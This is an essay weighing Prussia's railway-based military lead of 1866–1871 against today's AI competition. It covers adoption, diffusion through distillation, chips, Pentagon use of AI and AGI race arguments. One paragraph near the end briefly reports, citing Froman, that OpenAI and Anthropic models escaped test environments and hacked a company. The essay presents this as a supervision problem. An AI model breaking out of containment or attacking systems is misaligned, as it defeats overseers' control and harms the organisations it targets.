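Prussia kept its gains after its brief lead ended. The Treaty of Frankfurt ended the war with France in 1871, and the new German Empire was the dominant land power in Europe. Showalter says that Prussia changed the structure of the European state system between 1866 and 1871. Rivals copied its railway planning in the following years but could not undo that change.

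The gains from one war also helped Prussia in the next. Victory in 1866 brought it new territory and leadership of the North German Confederation, whose army had thirteen corps, up from Prussia's nine, and a first-line strength of over 550,000. The needle gun was out of date by 1870, but Prussia still had the soldiers the gun had helped it gain.

The National Interest concludes that such monopolies are fleeting but "often decisive in war". In its 1940 example, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up with German methods within a few years, but France had already fallen. A state has to use its lead before rivals catch up, as Moltke understood when he urged his government to decide for war early. Prussia needed much more than railways, including Bismarck's diplomacy and French neutrality in 1866.

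Horowitz's argument has a gap because it measures first-mover advantage mostly by how long rivals take to catch up. He considers permanent gains only when discussing artificial general intelligence, AI that could handle a broad range of problems. He thinks one country is unlikely to get far enough ahead in it to make its leadership permanent. Prussia never had that kind of technological lead, but it secured its gains by winning wars and changing borders, even though rivals could still catch up with its methods afterwards.

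### Horowitz in 2026

Horowitz worked on emerging capabilities at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) examines whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Strategic stability means that rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Citing his 2018 article, he still holds that technological leadership is "less than half the battle" for military power. He argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will do more than the technology itself to shape how people use AI and how that use affects nuclear risk.

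The article adds a cycle in how much people trust a technology. Early on, they expect too much of it and stop checking its output, a habit known as automation bias. Horowitz's examples include the Patriot missile system in 2003, when misplaced confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe led to deaths from friendly fire. After disappointments and accidents, users can trust the technology too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

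Horowitz's nineteenth-century example of distrust of new weapons is about rifles. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loaders, although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Prussia's breech-loader was about twenty years old when that war began.

In 2018 Horowitz worried mostly that a leading military would be too slow to reorganise around AI. In 2026 he also worries that armies will trust it too much as they adopt it, and he thinks this early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous one for nuclear weapons. An officer who trusts a faulty warning system may report an attack that is not happening. Training can help, because he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence. He also thinks that how fast AI improves, and how reliable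 it is when armies deploy it, will probably decide whether the pessimists about nuclear risk are right.

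## Does the comparison fit AI as it is now?

Horowitz likened AI to electricity and used the railway only for his points about reorganising and diffusion. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) found that electricity changed armies slowly, in many small ways, and mostly helped countries with a strong electrical industry. If AI follows the same path, it is unlikely to bring a quick, decisive victory like Prussia's at Königgrätz.

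### Electricity as a rival model

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change along with it. Ding and Dafoe's examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They argue that such a technology leads to a wide range of separate innovations in an army and also makes the factories that supply the army more productive. Both effects take decades, because people have to learn new skills, reorganise their work and invent equipment to go with the technology.

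In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores and make guns obsolete. Electricity instead gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, wireless, and electric range-finding for big guns. The dynamo dates from 1866, but electricity did not become widespread in American factories until the 1920s, and radar arrived only in the 1940s. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory would predict that kind of resistance.

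Armies followed civilian industry in electrical technology. The US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts while commercial utilities were moving to alternating current, and it eventually gave in because separate power systems cost too much. An army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Armies therefore depended on their countries' civilian engineers and suppliers. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904 and built good electric mines, but it had few electricians and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, it lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt its messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

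Russia was generally less developed than Britain, which could explain the gap without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore compared the same two countries on submarines, a disruptive technology of the same period with few uses.

| | Electricity | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Lighting, power, communications, gun control | Mainly attacking ships, some reconnaissance |
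| Effect on civilian industry | Helped make mass production possible | Very little |
| Time to spread | Several decades | About 13 years from the first modern boat to large fleets in all leading navies |
| Russia compared with Britain | Far behind | Much closer |

Russia's shipbuilding industry was weak too, but submarines needed only a small group of skilled engineers. Russia was "much closer" in submarines but still behind, since British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic and Russia's best class sank eight. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge the limits of a single case.

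By their criteria for a general-purpose technology, Prussia's use of the railway looks more like the submarine than like electricity. It had one main purpose, getting the army to the frontier, and a small staff section could master it. Prussia set up that section in 1864 and had its main success in 1870. If the railway counted as general-purpose, 1870 would be an awkward case for the theory, because France had the better network and lost.

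For AI, the theory predicts gains in intelligence, logistics, communications and decision support that add up over a long time, with no single plan that a strategist like Moltke could perfect before his rivals. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect would not come until around the 2050s. They also dispute Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Buying a commercial AI system would not transform an army, just as buying one dynamo would not electrify it. They expect the advantage to go to states whose armies can draw on a large pool of AI engineers.

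### How fast AI spreads

Prussia's rivals needed up to 25 years to copy its system, whereas AI companies copy each other's results in months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, and soon afterwards published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter such an open-weight model. In Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls K3 the best open-weight model and says China is staying about six to eight months behind the United States.

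In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect the falling cost of computing power to make AI more accessible. K3 is free to download but not especially cheap to run. McGuire notes that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), more than the price of some versions of the leading American models.

Part of the catching up comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to McGuire, a company doing this sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and avoids a large part of the cost of training. The White House and the three leading American AI companies accuse Chinese firms of doing this on a huge scale, and the US treasury secretary calls it theft. K3 often identifies itself as Claude, the model made by the American company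 Anthropic. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid rivals from using their models this way.

McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process and that Chinese companies still rely heavily on American computing power. But a leader that sells access to its model still gives rivals material to learn from, whereas a French officer could not have worked out the Prussian movement plan by riding a Prussian train. An essay in Lawfare concludes that racing ahead in AI often speeds up competitors.

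Chips spread much less easily. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and runs in data centres on advanced chips, almost all made by American firms. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire takes this as a sign that China is becoming more dependent on American technology, and he wants export controls to stop American chips anywhere from running Chinese models. But the same case shows that Chinese firms can get around the existing controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance.

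The railway comparison therefore partly fits how AI spreads. Horowitz's point that commercial demand makes a lead hard to keep applies even better to AI models than to railways, but it applies poorly to chips. For a country that has to import chips, a closer match is Russia in 1914, whose industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments and could not make its own when the war cut off imports.

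### What the American military does with AI

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) criticises the memo for taking an arms race for granted. The Pentagon had already opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, and that about 500,000 of them seemed to use AI almost every day. At the start of President Trump's second term, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI.

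Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a figure from another official that is higher than Harper's total, so officials are probably counting different things. Neither figure is much evidence of fighting power. Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes the sort of office work involved. Similarly, an officer who took the train to Berlin in 1860 used the railway without helping to mobilize the army.

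The Maven Smart System is nearer to operations. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Horowitz mentioned in 2018, and now combines satellite images, radar, ship tracking and intelligence on one screen. It had more than 100,000 users by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

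The closest counterpart to Moltke's railway section is the group of data scientists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide for the American forces. They used to work in a separate building and receive requests by email. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command seated them beside the officers running the movements. When officers brought them a problem, the data scientists had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

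One app picked out the incoming State Department cables that affected the use of bases or airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize for the commander what had moved in the past day and how much of it was late. Four or five people used to spend hours on that summary. These figures come from Ryan Samuelson, the command's own AI chief. They measure the speed of reporting, and faster reporting does not necessarily get cargo to the front sooner.

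Prussia's line commissions also put an officer next to a technical expert, so that part of the comparison holds. But Prussia formed its railway section in peacetime and revised its plans for years, while Transportation Command changed its seating after the war had started. Some of the tools are still in use, though the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department was only now looking at how to change its approach to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and that it was short of computing capacity. In November the department's AI office was adjusting to a new name ordered by Trump, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were asking it to tell the public more about its work.

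The comparison holds only in part for adoption. American forces use AI widely, and a few have changed how they work, but these changes don't amount to a reorganised army. American figures also don't show whether the United States is ahead of China in using AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it.

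### Reorganise now, or wait?

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces can assimilate it. He told Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed national security leaders for their paper, that an army that cannot do so is like a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Many of the leaders interviewed called adoption the decisive factor. Another expert said officials already had the information about AI but did not believe it in their gut, and needed to try the technology themselves. Danzig's comparison could almost describe the French at Metz, where trains stood in the station and nobody was willing to unload them.

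In *The Case for Caution*, Morgan Plummer (2025), a former army officer and defence official, agrees that AI is useful but argues against redesigning the armed forces around it yet. Plummer starts in the 1950s, when the US Army wrongly expected tactical nuclear weapons to dominate the next war. It replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" battle groups that could disperse and survive on a nuclear battlefield. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the groups were too small for long fights. The experiment took nearly ten years and left the army less ready for the missions it had. In the early 2000s the army began changing its formations again, for automated vehicles, under the Future Combat Systems programme. The technology did not mature, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars.

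Plummer worries most that AI will be unreliable against an enemy who is trying to fool it. In one test, marines reached an autonomous weapon undetected by hiding in a cardboard box. He would use AI now for intelligence, logistics, training and administration, replace the Pentagon's outdated computer systems, and have independent teams try to break any system before it helps to select or attack targets. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote in December 2025, but a higher score on a science test does not prove that a model can resist camouflage or jamming.

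Prussia's experience supports Danzig's case for organising and Plummer's case for testing. The Prussian army spent the two decades before 1870 testing and correcting its rail plans, and by then railways were a familiar technology. AI changes much faster, so building a force around any one model is risky. In its January memo, the Pentagon tries to address this by requiring systems whose parts it can replace as fast as the commercial market moves. The railway comparison supports reorganising but gives little guidance on a technology that may change before the reorganisation is finished.

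### A railway could not plan a campaign

Horowitz's 2018 article considered only narrow AI. Today's leading models can write software, analyse documents and plan a series of actions. Pruet and colleagues expect such general systems to change international security more than tools for image recognition or targeting. The Prussian staff planned the mobilization and used the railway to carry it out. A general AI system can also do some of the staff's work, as the tools at Transportation Command already do on a small scale.

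AI can also do things nobody asked for. Froman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents in which their models escaped from a test environment and hacked a company. Prussian railwaymen worried about late trains and blocked platforms, but their locomotives could not act on their own. An army that relies on AI agents has to supervise them somewhat as it supervises people, and the railway offers no model for supervising machines this way.

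AI is also speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop in which each system helps build a better one. Croxton (2026) writes in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive as soon as 2027.

In a hypothetical example from Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced by a century. The United States plans twelve new Columbia-class submarines, which are useful as a nuclear deterrent only if enemies cannot find them. Before the last one went on its first patrol, detection would be fifty years beyond the level the navy had expected it to reach by the end of the submarines' service.

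The railway comparison fails on this point because a better timetable moved troops faster but did not help Krupp design a better gun or Prussia invent a better train. Ding and Dafoe's electricity model has a similar problem. Its long delays come from the time people need to invent complementary equipment and learn new skills, and AI could do part of that work itself. Ding and Dafoe mention autonomy as a difference between AI and electricity but do not adjust their forecast for it. Some of the delay would still remain, because research done by AI would not by itself replace old Pentagon computers or persuade an officer who feels threatened.

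### Could a small lead become decisive?

If AI speeds up AI research, the leading country's next model arrives sooner and speeds up research again, so its lead grows instead of shrinking. A country that reached the tenfold research speed of the submarine example seven months before its rival could use those months to do research that would have taken almost six years at the old pace. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI leads to superintelligence, but that adoption and diffusion matter more if progress stays uneven and eventually hits limits.

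In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn favour the second possibility. They argue that nobody can plan a race to AGI when researchers do not agree on what it is. They thought superintelligence was unlikely to be close, because the best models still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up, much as they had in 2022. They also argue that inventing something first is rarely enough. The German Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford dominated the early car market because it was better at production. They want the government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its data systems and spend billions on procurement. They say China already puts more emphasis on spreading practical uses quickly.

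Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to stop chasing AGI at the expense of technology it can use now, though they do not want it to ignore AGI. Their description of the models was soon out of date. By February 2026 some systems had an early form of long-term memory, according to Pruet and colleagues, and by November the experts in Croxton's article thought superintelligence might be only a year away. Their argument about adoption has held up better. They cite industry surveys in which 88 per cent of AI pilot projects never reached production, and a more capable model is still hard to fit into a large bureaucracy. But if the feedback loop becomes strong enough, a country that is slow to adopt AI could still get further ahead.

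Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead in AI could achieve. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not allow a country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. The attacker could not test such a strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. A country with a huge economic and military advantage therefore still could not invade safely. Prussia could march on Vienna and Paris because Austria and France had no comparable deterrent.

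The comparison with Prussia's short but decisive lead therefore holds only in part. A brief advantage in AI could still bring lasting gains, but probably not in the same way, and the advantage might not be brief. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if the rival could never gain it. Moltke argued for an early war in 1866 out of a similar fear of waiting.
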